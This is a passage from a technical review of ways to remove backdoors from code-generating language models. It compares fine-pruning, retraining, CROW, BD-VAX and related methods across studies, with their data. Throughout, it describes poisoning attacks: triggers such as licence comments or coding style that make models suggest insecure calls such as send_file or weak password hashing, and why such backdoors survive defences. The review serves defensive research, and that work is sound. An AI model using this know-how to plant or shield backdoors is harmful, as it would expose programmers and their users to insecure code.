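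GELU also weakens the case against retraining without pruning, because it lets a small gradient through to neurons that ReLU would shut off completely. Rubel and colleagues retrain with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a small but consistent gradient can produce a full-sized step. Nearly inactive neurons in a code model may therefore change more during retraining than the original argument implies.

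### Choosing the settings

Aghakhani and colleagues used 10,000 clean Python files for both ranking neurons and retraining. Rubel and colleagues ranked neurons on 20,000 clean samples and retrained on 3 GB of clean code. A larger set is more likely to activate neurons like D in the example, and it gives the model more examples to learn from during retraining. It is also harder to keep clean, a problem Rubel and colleagues consider similar in difficulty to training the original model safely.

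Pruning and retraining can fail if even a few of the retraining files are poisoned. When Aghakhani and colleagues included ten poisoned files among their 10,000, pruning and three epochs (passes through the data) of retraining weakened none of the three attacks they tested. The poisoned files more likely taught the model the backdoor again during retraining than changed the ranking of neurons. In the six-neuron example, one triggered input per thousand would raise B's mean only from 0.01 to about 0.013, which would not change its rank. A defender with limited time for inspecting code should therefore start with the retraining set.

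Aghakhani and colleagues ranked all 81,920 neurons together, so the least active were pruned first regardless of layer. But typical activations differ between layers, so a single ranking may take most of its neurons from a few layers. A quota for each layer prevents this, but it also removes neurons from layers that may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

The closest comparison is *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025), which pruned attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, in a sentiment classifier. With retraining alone, a trigger based on sentence structure still changed 41.7% of negative labels to positive. Pruning from a single ranking of all heads reduced this to 31.7%. Pruning by layer quotas, which rose from 20% of heads in the early layers to 80% in the deepest, reduced it only to 37.4% but left accuracy on clean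 text about one point higher. The two methods also scored heads differently, by gradient and by variance, so the quotas may not explain the difference in results.

Some evidence supports concentrating pruning on the upper layers of a code model. In *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) grouped each layer's activations in a backdoored defect detector into 50 clusters. Functions with the trigger were scattered across all the clusters in the lower six layers, but a large share of them fell into one cluster in the upper six. This suggests that the upper layers process triggered code distinctively, but it doesn't show that particular neurons there are inactive on clean code.

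A fixed limit on lost performance is an easy way to decide how much to prune. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses one for its fine-pruning baseline, pruning the largest share between 10% and 95% that keeps performance within 2.5% of the starting level. A stricter limit protects the model's abilities but may stop the pruning before it affects the backdoor. Chapagain and colleagues found that lowering the minimum accuracy from 95% to 85% weakened the backdoor with no significant loss on clean text. In code models, however, Rubel and colleagues found that pruning 8% removed no more of the backdoor than pruning 4% in five of the six attacks they tested. It is therefore sensible to stop at the first sharp drop in the backdoor's success rate and prune further only if needed.

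The defender also needs a quick way to measure a code model's performance during pruning, because running a full set of programming tasks after each step is slow. Perplexity on clean code is fast enough. The defender should calculate it on files that weren't used to rank the neurons, as Aghakhani and colleagues did with files separate from their repair set, and then run programming tasks only at the few points where they might stop pruning.

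The number of retraining epochs means little without the size of the dataset, since one pass through a large set can involve more updates than ten through a small one. Liu and colleagues retrained until the results stopped improving, which took minutes. Rubel and colleagues trained for one epoch on their 3 GB of data. Aghakhani and colleagues used a smaller set of 10,000 files, and more passes helped. In their starting model, 80% of prompts produced the simplest attack's payload at least once in ten completions. That share fell to 70% after three epochs and 55% after ten. Repeating a small set many times also risks overfitting, so the defender should test coding ability after each epoch.

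### When backdoor neurons are not dormant

The ranking can identify a backdoor only if the backdoor's neurons are inactive on clean inputs, which is doubtful for code models. If the trigger is a common licence comment, neurons that detect it will also be active on clean files with that comment. Similarly, neurons that help generate a `send_file` payload may also be needed for legitimate uses of the function.

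Clean files that contain the trigger activate the backdoor's neurons, which protects those neurons from pruning. But the files also help retraining, because they show the model safe code after the trigger, and retraining needs such examples to weaken the link between the trigger and unsafe code.

A backdoor can also work without any dormant neurons. Liu and colleagues point out that a trigger might suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or activate ordinary neurons more strongly than usual. In both cases the neurons have normal average activations on clean inputs, so they don't rank among the first to be pruned.

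An experiment outside code shows how pruning fails under these conditions. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in spiking neural networks, whose neurons send pulses instead of continuous values. They changed only the timing of events in the poisoned recordings and kept the correct labels. They then ranked the neurons in one late layer by firing rate on 2,000 clean samples and pruned the least active first until accuracy had fallen by four points. The attack success rate did not change in three of the six combinations of dataset and network. The largest drop was 28 points, with a standard error of 27, so it could easily be due to chance.

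Riaño and colleagues argue that a model has to learn such a trigger with the same neurons it uses for clean examples of that class. This is plausible, but they did not measure the overlap. They also skipped retraining, which they expect would restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. The 2018 results suggest otherwise, since retraining was the step that weakened backdoors in shared neurons. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on pruning alone, but provides little evidence about pruning followed by retraining.

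Tests on language models also give mixed support to the assumption. *SynGhost* (2024) describes an attack on text classifiers that stayed effective until pruning had removed 35% of the neurons on one task and 45% on another. At 50%, the classifiers were no longer usable, so the defender has only a narrow range of pruning levels to choose from. Li and colleagues studied a trigger that makes a chat model answer harmful requests. In the middle layers, the trigger moved the activations for these requests away from those for other harmful requests and towards those for harmless ones. Searching for inactive neurons is poorly suited to finding a backdoor that makes its inputs resemble ordinary ones, although the overall pattern could still hide a few distinctive neurons, which newer methods look for directly.

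How well pruning works may depend on what the backdoor does. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested pruning by structure, by weight size and at random, but not by activation. Removing whole attention heads or feed-forward layers disabled a backdoor that stopped a model from refusing requests, with less harm to its general knowledge. For a backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers, removing half of these components cut the attack success rate from 46% to about 26%, but also lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 0.58 to about 0.44. That backdoor was at least as spread out as the model's ordinary abilities, so no ranking of these components is likely to separate the two cleanly.

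Even a backdoor that sits in dormant neurons may survive pruning. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes an attack that uses such neurons. It notes that they are candidates for pruning because they have little effect on ordinary outputs, but it doesn't establish that a particular pruning rule will remove the payload. The rule might stop too early or remove only some of the neurons involved.

Retraining also has a limit, because it starts from weights the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that some starting weights would lead retraining on clean data to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before retraining. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, because retraining would then amount to training the model from scratch, but they do not determine how much is needed.

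## What pruning and retraining has achieved on code models

Three teams have tried pruning and retraining on backdoored code models, each to see whether its own attacks would survive. Aghakhani et al. and Rubel et al. tested it on the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model. Li, Liu et al. (2023), in *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, tested it on PLBART, a 12-layer model they used to translate code, fix bugs and detect defects. Both models were small even at the time. A team presenting a new attack also has little reason to tune the defence, so a careful defender might do better.

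### Repair with 10,000 files

Aghakhani and colleagues trained CodeGen on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned, so that it would suggest Flask's unsafe `send_file` where programmers needed `send_from_directory`. They compared three attacks. The plain attack put the unsafe call in ordinary code, the docstring attack put it in the descriptive text that accompanies Python code, and TrojanPuzzle never showed the model the complete call.

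To repair each model, they pruned the 4% of its neurons that were least active on 10,000 clean files, then retrained the model on those files for up to ten epochs. They then took 40 prompts from other repositories and counted how many produced the payload at least once in ten completions. In a second series of repairs, they added ten poisoned files to the repair data.

| Attack | Before repair | Clean files, 3 epochs | Clean files, 10 epochs | Ten poisoned files added, 3 epochs | Ten poisoned files added, 10 epochs |
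|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 70% | 55% | 80% | 65% |
| Docstring | 77.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 80% | 67.5% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 55% | 37.5% | 25% | 55% | 25% |

After ten epochs of retraining on clean files, attack success rates fell by 25 to 30 points. The plain attack worked on 22 of 40 prompts (55%), down from 32. That drop is probably more than chance, but the 55% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 70%. Pruning 8% of the neurons weakened the attacks more at first, but after ten epochs the results were similar with or without pruning.

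The plain and docstring attacks clearly stayed above the unpoisoned base model's rate of 12.5%, which is the standard for comparison. TrojanPuzzle ended at ten of the 40 prompts, compared with five for the base model, but 40 prompts are too few to reliably distinguish the two results.

The ten poisoned files made up 0.1% of the repair data, half the proportion in the original training set. After three epochs, they had cancelled all the benefit of the repair. After ten epochs, the plain and docstring attacks still scored 10 and 15 points higher than after a clean repair, while TrojanPuzzle scored no higher. Longer retraining therefore recovered part of the benefit, but a defender who stops early could get none.

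### Repair with 3 GB of code

Rubel and colleagues followed the same procedure with much more code, pruning 4% or 8% of the neurons and retraining for one epoch on 3 GB of clean Python. They repaired six backdoored models and tested each on 120 prompts, with and without the trigger. They had only 91 prompts for the password-hashing backdoor because their dataset contained too few suitable files.

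Two of the six backdoors came from a generalised form of TrojanPuzzle. The other four came from a new variant, the directional-map attack, whose trigger doesn't need to share a word with the payload. The table gives the results for 4% pruning. Each cell shows the rate with the trigger, then the rate without it.

| Payload and attack | Insecure completions, before | Insecure completions, after | Prompts with at least one in ten, before | Prompts with at least one in ten, after |
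|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe file loading, TrojanPuzzle type | 66% / 5% | 12% / 11% | 84% / 15% | 29% / 23% |
| Weak password hashing, TrojanPuzzle type | 68% / 0% | 15% / 0% | 91% / 0% | 48% / 2% |
| Unsafe file loading, directional map | 64% / 7% | 7% / 9% | 86% / 22% | 22% / 25% |
| ECB encryption, directional map | 57% / 5% | 7% / 6% | 79% / 21% | 25% / 18% |
| Unverified certificates, directional map | 17% / 5% | 4% / 2% | 43% / 21% | 16% / 12% |
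| Unsafe YAML loading, directional map | 41% / 5% | 1% / 0% | 79% / 30% | 5% / 3% |

In five of the six models, the trigger made little difference after the repair, and the remaining gaps were not statistically significant. The YAML repair also reduced the insecure code that had spread to ordinary prompts. The share of prompts without the trigger that produced the payload at least once fell from 30% to 3%.

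The file-loading results are less reassuring when compared with a clean model. CodeGen trained only on clean data wrote `send_file` in 3% of completions for the triggered prompts. The repaired model in the table's first row wrote it in 12%, and in 11% without the trigger. With 120 prompts, the difference between 3% and 12% is probably not due to chance. The repair seems to have removed the trigger's effect but left some of the unsafe behavior, which now appears with or without the trigger.

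Unpoisoned code can also be insecure. Aghakhani and colleagues found 504 uses of `send_file` in the 18,310 public repositories they collected. Retraining on such code can teach a model how often programmers make the insecure choice, but it won't reliably make the model's code more secure than theirs.

The hashing backdoor, which makes the model choose too few iterations when it hashes a password, partly survived. Pruning 8% instead of 4% lowered the share of affected prompts from 48% to 39%, compared with 3% without the trigger. The average share of insecure completions was 11% with the trigger and zero without it, but Rubel and colleagues' strict test for averages gave a p-value of 0.06, so the model would have passed if that had been the only test.

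This backdoor may have survived because the repair data contained too few relevant examples. The team used 40 suitable files to make the poison and had 91 left for testing. If those 131 were all the suitable files in their 50 GB pool, the 3 GB repair set would have contained about eight. The trigger was a copyright notice of a kind found in about 9% of all files, so the retraining data included many harmless examples of it, but probably very few in which a programmer also had to choose an iteration count. This was also one of the strongest backdoors before the repair, which may be another reason it survived.

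### Why the two CodeGen studies reached different verdicts

Aghakhani and colleagues concluded that fine-pruning did not fully mitigate the attacks and harmed the models' general performance, while Rubel and colleagues called it a viable defence. However, their results were close for the one combination on which both teams tested it, a TrojanPuzzle-type attack with the `send_file` payload. After 4% pruning and retraining, 25% of prompts still produced the payload at least once in ten completions in Aghakhani and colleagues' study, compared with 29% in Rubel and colleagues' later study.

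Much of the disagreement comes from the plain and docstring attacks, which still worked on more than half of the prompts. Rubel and colleagues did not test those attacks because they display the payload openly, and the study was about poison that static analysis (software that scans code for known insecure patterns) can't easily find. Their conclusion therefore doesn't cover the simplest way to poison a code model.

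The teams also judged success against different baselines. Rubel and colleagues could compare results from the same prompt with and without a licence line. In the main experiment by Aghakhani and colleagues, the trigger was the programming task itself, a Flask function that serves a requested file. Removing the trigger would have left no task on which to test the payload, so they could only use a model without the backdoor as the baseline.

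The two studies also scored results differently. Aghakhani and colleagues sampled at three temperatures and reported the highest rate, which pushes the rate up because the results are noisy. Rubel and colleagues used a single temperature. They also reported the average share of insecure completions, which looks more favourable (12% for file loading, against 29% of prompts).

The amount of repair data probably matters most. Rubel and colleagues retrained on roughly 30 times as much distinct code as Aghakhani and colleagues, whose 10,000 files come to about 0.1 GB at the average file size in their dataset. Aghakhani and colleagues found only 88 files that call `send_from_directory` in 2.22 GB of code. At that rate, their repair set would have contained about four of these relevant examples, which the model saw ten times each. A 3 GB set with the same mix would contain about 120.

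Rubel and colleagues also trained at a learning rate of 0.00005, five times the rate Aghakhani and colleagues give for their training. A higher rate changes the weights more at each step. Rubel and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training data and Aghakhani and colleagues only 0.2%, so the strength of the poisoning doesn't explain the difference in results.

Overlap between repair and test data is also an unlikely explanation. Rubel and colleagues drew both from the same 50 GB pool, but even if they did not keep the two sets separate, a random 3 GB sample would include only about seven of the 120 test files. But neither team varied the amount of repair data alone, so its importance remains an inference.

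### What pruning adds to retraining

Neither CodeGen study included a model that was retrained without pruning, so the results show the effect of pruning and retraining together but not whether pruning contributed to it.

Another experiment by Aghakhani and colleagues suggests that pruning may have contributed little. They kept training the unpruned file-loading models on the original data, including all the poisoned files. Between the second and tenth epochs, the share of prompts that produced the payload fell from 72.5% to 45% for the plain attack, from 77.5% to 50% for the docstring attack, and from 52.5% to 17.5% for TrojanPuzzle. All three final rates were lower than those after pruning and retraining on clean data.

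The comparison between the two methods is unfair because the extra eight epochs on 80,000 files gave the model 6.4 times as many examples as ten epochs on 10,000 files. The starting rates also differ by up to three prompts from those reported for the repair, although the models were at the same stage of training. But if training on poisoned data can weaken a backdoor this much, a similar fall after pruning and clean retraining can't be credited to the pruning.

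Li, Liu and colleagues made the missing comparison between fine-tuning with and without pruning. They planted backdoors in PLBART during pre-training, then fine-tuned both pruned and unpruned models on clean data, as users would for their own tasks. The difference between the two shows what pruning added.

The first repair removed half the neurons from one linear layer in the last decoder layer, those with the lowest activations on clean inputs. If all 12 transformer layers have the same number of neurons, that is about 4% of the total, the same share as in the CodeGen tests, but all from one layer. Depending on the trigger, the backdoored model inserted an infinite loop, deleted a statement, or changed an operator, such as "equal" to "not equal". The table averages attack success rates over four or five tasks and includes a second repair, which reset the decoder's final linear layer and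 the model's output layer before fine-tuning.

| Payload | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Resetting the last layers, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a faulty loop | 87% | 78% | 0% |
| Delete a statement | 65% | 59% | 64% |
| Change an operator | 48% | 33% | 1% |

Pruning lowered the attack success rate by ten percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely, even for the same payload. When the payload was an inserted loop, the rate fell by only 0.7 points for translating C# into Java, but by 26 points for fixing bugs in medium-length functions. The two classification tasks also differed. Pruning cut the rate by about ten points for defect detection. For clone detection, it had no effect with one target label and lowered the rate from 99% to 70% with the other.

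Li, Liu and colleagues also used a stricter measure that counts an attack as successful only if the model gets the rest of the function right. By this measure, the operator attack's success rate on Java-to-C# translation fell from 40% to 24%. A repair that damages the model's coding ability would also lower this score, so a drop alone doesn't show that the backdoor was weakened.

Resetting the last layers almost completely removed the insertion and operator payloads but hardly affected the deletion payload. The team suspects that the last layers hold the parts of the backdoor that generate extra content. If so, the best place to prune depends on the payload, which the defender may not know.

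The paper reports that the reset reduced exactly correct translations from 66.7% to 56.9% in one direction and from 66.0% to 55.9% in the other. Those starting scores match the paper's results for CodeT5, but the defence tests used PLBART, which started at 64.6% and 65.2%. The true loss may therefore be eight or nine points instead of ten. The paper gives no scores on clean inputs for the pruned models, so the effect of pruning on normal translation accuracy in this experiment is unknown.

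The learning rate had a larger effect than pruning. In a separate test, Li, Liu and colleagues retrained unpruned PLBART to fix bugs in short functions and tracked the insertion payload's attack success rate over 30,000 steps. At the usual learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.00005, the attack success rate fell at first and then levelled off near 65%. At 0.0005 and 0.001, it dropped sharply within about 1,000 steps. Pruning had lowered the attack success rate by only 3.4 points on the same task.

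This fits the idea that Rubel and colleagues' higher learning rate helped their repair, though a rate of 0.00005 was not enough for PLBART, whose backdoor had been trained much more deeply, over 100,000 steps with half the data poisoned. High learning rates can also erase useful knowledge, which the test didn't measure, so a defender who tries one should keep earlier checkpoints.

Taken together, the experiments suggest that pruning contributes modestly to removing backdoors. Anyone repairing a model should also retrain an unpruned copy with the same data and settings for comparison. If the two copies have similar payload rates, the unpruned one is the safer choice because it hasn't lost neurons that matter only for rare tasks.

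### The effect on coding ability

Aghakhani and colleagues found that pruning and retraining slightly lowered scores on HumanEval. Averaged over the three attacks, pass@1 fell by 0.24 points to 4.85%, and pass@50 fell by 1.25 points to 13.21%. Pruning accounted for a little under half of each loss. Retraining, which is meant to restore the model's ability, accounted for the rest, possibly because the model overfitted to a small set of files. The model with the TrojanPuzzle backdoor lost the most, with pass@50 falling by 3.38 points.

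Rubel and colleagues found no general loss in coding performance. After 4% pruning and retraining, pass@1 rose from 5.1–5.3% to 5.5–5.8%, about the level of their clean model. Changes in pass@100 ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 3.0. Average perplexity improved from 3.52 to 3.49, then returned to 3.52 after 8% pruning.

The repaired models had trained on an extra 3 GB of code that the clean model had not seen, so these gains don't show that pruning was harmless. The extra training could have hidden damage from pruning, and the slightly worse perplexity at 8% is consistent with that. A fair comparison would give the clean model the same extra training.

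A loss is also hard to detect in a model this weak. With a pass@1 of about 5%, CodeGen solves roughly eight of HumanEval's 164 tasks when it attempts each one once. A repair that halved its ability would lower the score by only 2.5 percentage points, or four tasks. The standard error with one attempt per task is 1.7 points. Sampling each task repeatedly and comparing the original and repaired models on the same tasks reduce that error, but the measured loss of 0.24 points amounts to less than half a task.

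The changes were also small compared with those from ordinary training. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained CodeGen on clean data, without poison or pruning, its pass@50 score rose from 13.2% after one epoch to 17.7% after three. A drop of 1.25 points after ten more epochs could easily be unrelated to the repair.

However, these losses are small only in absolute terms. Pass@1 and pass@50 fell by about 5% and 9% of their starting scores. If a model that solves 70% of the tasks lost the same proportions, its score would drop by 3 to 6 points, which its users might notice. We can't tell from the CodeGen results whether such a model would lose that much. Neither study measured whether the models still wrote working code in the areas where they had been attacked.

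### Newer and larger models

Both CodeGen teams also poisoned larger versions of the model, up to 2.7 billion parameters in one study and 6 billion in the other, but reported repairs only for the 350-million-parameter version. No one appears to have published a test of the full method, pruning by activation and then retraining, on a larger code model. Some newer studies have tested parts of it.

Min and colleagues tested pruning and clean retraining separately on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama. The backdoor made the model insert a line that prints a fixed word. Without either defence, the larger version inserted this line in 73% of its answers to triggered prompts, and each defence reduced that rate only marginally.

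This was a weak version of both steps. The team pruned the smallest weights without checking which neurons clean code activates, and retrained on 100 general instructions rather than thousands of code files. The result is evidence against quick repairs, but it doesn't show how pruning and retraining with a large set of clean code would perform. In the same study, the effect of retraining on a 7-billion-parameter chat model depended heavily on the payload. The success rate of a backdoor that made its answers negative or biased fell from 65% to 22%, while that of a backdoor that made it refuse requests rose from 94.5% to 98.5%.

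Retraining on more varied code doesn't necessarily help either. *Poison with Style* (2026) uses a programmer's code formatting style as the trigger. Retraining the poisoned model on harmless code in many popular styles reduced the attack success rate only slightly, and the rate remained clearly higher for prompts with the trigger than for those without it. The retraining data was chosen with this kind of trigger in mind, so the failure is stronger evidence against retraining than a failure with unrelated examples would be.

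*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, a 2026 paper on weight editing, tested several existing defences against two code-injection backdoors. The best defences left attack success rates of 74% and 33%. Backdoors in current models can therefore survive many existing defences, although these results don't isolate the effect of fine-pruning.

The most promising recent pruning result comes from Li, Han and colleagues, who first search for an input that sets off the backdoor. They then compare each neuron's average activation with and without that input, and weaken the neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign, instead of looking for inactive neurons. On six general language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms while changing only 0.1% of neurons. The models kept about 97% of their performance on tests that included HumanEval.

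Those backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, and that behaviour may be easier to separate from programming than an insecure function call is. The method also requires finding an input that activates the backdoor, whereas ordinary fine-pruning needs only clean code.

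## Repairing a model when the trigger is unknown

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train the model on triggered prompts paired with correct answers, so the repair has to rely on clean examples, or on backdoors that the defender plants and then removes. Several recent methods repair text-generating models this way. Most of the tests used chat models, but three of the methods also have results on code.

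### Retraining on clean examples

The simplest repair is to keep training the model on clean examples. This often fails because the training loss is measured only on prompts without the trigger. A backdoored model already answers those prompts well, so removing the backdoor would not lower the loss. The backdoor weakens only if training happens to change the weights it depends on.

Training on more clean text doesn't remove a backdoor by itself. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored language models on about 84 million tokens of clean web text, and the backdoors stayed as strong as before.

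The learning rate seems to matter more, as it did for PLBART. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) used lower learning rates to repeat Min and colleagues' CodeLlama test, in which the backdoor inserts a print statement. The table shows the attack success rate before and after plain retraining.

| Study | Clean examples | Weights trained | Learning rate | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
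|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 100 | adapter | probably 0.001 | 63% → 3% | 73% → 10% |
| Li and Kim | 200 | adapter | 0.0002 | 67% → 31% | 76% → 46% |
| Li and Kim | 200 | all | 0.00001 | 67% → 64% | 76% → 71% |

Min and colleagues call the rival defences only marginally effective on the larger model. Their figures support this for pruning and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), but not for retraining. They give no separate learning rate for plain retraining, so they probably used the same rate as for their own method. Li and Kim also tried plain retraining at a learning rate of 0.001 and found a large drop in attack success.

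A high learning rate can therefore remove much of a simple code backdoor without any special method, though these tests don't show how well the retrained models still program.

### CROW: penalising abrupt changes between layers

CROW, the constrained retraining method from Min and colleagues, adds a penalty that should also affect behaviour on triggered prompts. The penalty is based on a comparison of a clean and a backdoored Llama-2 chat model. Each token's vector changed smoothly from layer to layer in the clean model, but triggered prompts caused abrupt changes in the early and middle layers of the backdoored one.

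CROW measures these changes with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$, in a model with $N$ layers and a text of $T$ tokens. The consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\ell=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-\cos(h_{\ell,t},\,h_{\ell-1,t})\bigr).$$

The defender has no triggered prompts, so CROW disturbs clean ones instead. Each training step works as follows:

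1. Run a batch of clean examples through the model and calculate $L_{\text{cons}}$.
2. Find the gradient $G$ of this loss with respect to the token embeddings $h_0$, the vectors that enter the first layer.
3. Move every entry of the embeddings by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, which gives $h_0 + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(G)$.
4. Run the disturbed embeddings through the model and calculate the consistency loss again, as $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$.
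5. Update the weights to reduce $L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$, where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the undisturbed text.

The argument for the penalty is that a trigger starts as a change in the embeddings, which the layers then amplify. If each of 32 layers enlarges a change by 10%, the change ends up 21 times as large. At 1% per layer, it grows by less than 40% in total. Min and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps the growth per layer close to zero.

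This argument has a gap because the loss compares a layer's output with its input, whereas amplification depends on how much the output changes when the input changes. A layer could pass clean and slightly disturbed code through almost unchanged and still react strongly to one rare token. The evidence for CROW is therefore mainly experimental.

On code, CROW reduced the attack success rate from 63.4% to 0.87% for the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama and from 73.0% to 3.0% for the 13-billion version. The smaller model's result is hard to distinguish from plain retraining's 3.07%. If the test prompts were HumanEval's 164 tasks, 0.87% can only be one answer in 115 and 3.07% would be five in 163, a difference of four answers that could easily be chance. The team must then have left some answers out, perhaps because they contained no code.

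Min and colleagues measured usefulness with MT-Bench, in which another language model grades answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 10. CROW raised the smaller model's score from 3.00 to 3.95 and the larger one's from 3.18 to 4.53, but plain retraining raised them further, to 4.76 and 4.83. Each repair may have undone some of the damage from the poisoned training. These scores are weak evidence about coding ability because MT-Bench doesn't run programs against unit tests.

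CROW needs little data or computing time. With 100 general instructions as training data, five epochs of adapter training on a single A100 processor took 2.2 minutes for the smaller code model and 3.8 minutes for the larger one. The size of the disturbance made little difference, and Min and colleagues recommend $\epsilon = 0.1$.

The weight $\alpha$ is harder to set. On the smaller code model, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 left the attack success rate at 4.4%, 5.5 left it at 0.9%, and 7 brought it to zero. But the MT-Bench score fell from 3.95 at 5.5 to 3.50 at 7 and 3.23 at 11. The model computes by changing its vectors between layers, and an $\alpha$ that is too high restricts those changes too much.

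The right value of $\alpha$ also depends on the payload. Min and colleagues used 5.5 for code injection and 11 for backdoors that make a chat model refuse requests. One of these refusal backdoors still worked on 19.6% of prompts after the repair, and raising $\alpha$ further lowered that rate. A defender who doesn't know the payload can't choose $\alpha$ this way. An attacker could also train a backdoor to avoid abrupt changes between layers, which Min and colleagues did not test.

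Li and Kim attribute a good part of CROW's success to its learning rate of 0.001, which is at least five times the usual rate for adapters. When they trained all the weights at 0.00001, CROW left attack success rates of 24% and 25% on the two code models. Retraining without CROW's penalty at that rate left 64% and 71%, so the penalty also helps. A defender who uses CROW should also retrain a copy without the penalty at the same learning rate and compare the two models on programming tasks.

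### BD-VAX: locating a backdoor by planting others

To develop BD-VAX, Li and Kim first studied where a backdoor is stored in a model. They poisoned a Llama-2 chat model and then reversed parts of the resulting weight changes. The backdoor kept working after they reversed the changes in the attention blocks. To remove it, they had to reverse the changes in at least 12 consecutive feed-forward blocks. The backdoor also still worked when they shuffled the changes among blocks. This redundancy helps explain why pruning a single layer often fails.

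BD-VAX looks for the affected weights by planting new backdoors in the suspect model and recording what changes. It works on channels, the groups of weights that belong to one neuron in a feed-forward block:

1. Take 500 clean examples, and make a poisoned copy of each with an invented trigger and payload.
2. Train one copy of the suspect model on both sets, and another copy on the clean set alone.
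3. Subtract the clean copy's weights from the poisoned copy's, which gives $\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{bd}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}$.
4. Repeat with different examples, triggers and payloads, for six pairs in all.
5. Score every channel by how much it changed and how consistently.
6. In the suspect model, reset the highest-scoring channels to random values. In an adapter, set them to zero.
7. Retrain the result on 200 clean examples for five epochs.

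Both copies in a pair start from the same suspect model, so the attacker's backdoor is in both and mostly cancels out in the subtraction. The method therefore needs no clean reference model. With $N$ pairs, the score for channel $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\}.$$

The left-hand term is the average size of the change. The other term raises the score of channels that change in the same direction across pairs. Suppose one channel changes by (0.03, 0.04) in each of two pairs, while another changes by (0.03, 0.04) in one pair and (−0.03, −0.04) in the other. Both have an average size of 0.05. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the setting Li and Kim use, the consistent channel scores 0.06 and the inconsistent one 0.05.

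In practice, the score's effectiveness against the backdoor comes mostly from the size of the change. On a refusal backdoor, ranking by size alone left an attack success rate of 10.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full score and 77.0% for direction alone. The full score preserved slightly more general ability.

BD-VAX worked well on code models. When Li and Kim used it to repair all the weights, the attack success rate fell from 67.4% to 2.0% for the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama and from 76.3% to 3.2% for the 13-billion version. Repairing only an adapter left success rates of 3.4% and 6.1%, respectively. They also tested a form of fine-pruning that chose neurons by weight size as well as activation, which left 14.7% on the smaller model and 3.8% on the larger one, where the advantage of full repair with BD-VAX is negligible.

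Li and Kim did not test whether the repaired code models could still program. Their closest evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of math word problems, on which a Llama-2 chat model scored 23.0% before poisoning and 13.6% after it. Resetting 1% of the channels raised the score to 19.6% and left an attack success rate of 6.0%. Resetting 3%, the setting they chose, gave a score of 17.6% and an attack success rate of 2.5%. Resetting 5% lowered the score to 9.2% without reducing the attack success rate further, so starting with a small share of channels is sensible.

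BD-VAX needs more training and clean data than CROW. It locates the channels using 12 training runs that together cover 9,000 examples per pass through the data. Up to 3,000 of these are distinct clean examples, in addition to the 200 used for the final retraining.

The main weakness is the assumption that planted backdoors use the same channels as the attacker's. The assumption held when the payloads were similar. Li and Kim located channels by planting backdoors that triggered insulting replies. Targeting those channels cut the success rate of an insult backdoor with a different trigger design from 60% to 5%, but reduced a refusal backdoor's rate only from 98.8% to 84.3%. A defender should therefore plant backdoors with code payloads, probably of several kinds.

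The backdoor's location also varies with the model. On a Mistral adapter, Li and Kim had to remove attention heads as well as feed-forward channels. The backdoor still worked 53% of the time after they removed two heads, and 8% after they removed eight. They could tune the number of heads because they knew the real trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could keep one planted backdoor out of the search and use it to test the setting.

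### Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning

Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning, from Li, Han and colleagues, ranks neurons by how strongly they respond to a trigger-like input. It compares activations in the unmodified suspect model, whereas BD-VAX compares weights after new training.

The search doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because similar inputs often activate the backdoor too. Li, Han and colleagues found that triggers made by splitting up words also set off the backdoors they studied. Moving the trigger within the prompt usually made little difference, but one trigger worked on 33 of 50 prompts when it came first and on only 9 when it came last.

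These backdoors make the models comply with harmful requests rather than write insecure code. The models retained an average of 97% of their performance across three tests, one of which was HumanEval. If the other two scores did not change, the HumanEval score could have fallen by 9% in relative terms.

The method would need a new search objective to find a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code. It looks for tokens that make the model process a harmful request like a harmless one, but a request for a function that serves files is harmless with or without the trigger. A defender might instead search for tokens that make insecure completions more likely, though this requires a guess about the payload.

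### LIRA: changing how the model reads the prompt

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) contains the most relevant test on code, because the payload is insecure code instead of a fixed line. To use its method, LIRA, the defender needs to know what kind of behaviour the attacker wants, but doesn't need to know the trigger. The defender plants a backdoor with the same aim, then trains the model to treat a prompt containing the planted trigger as if the trigger were absent.

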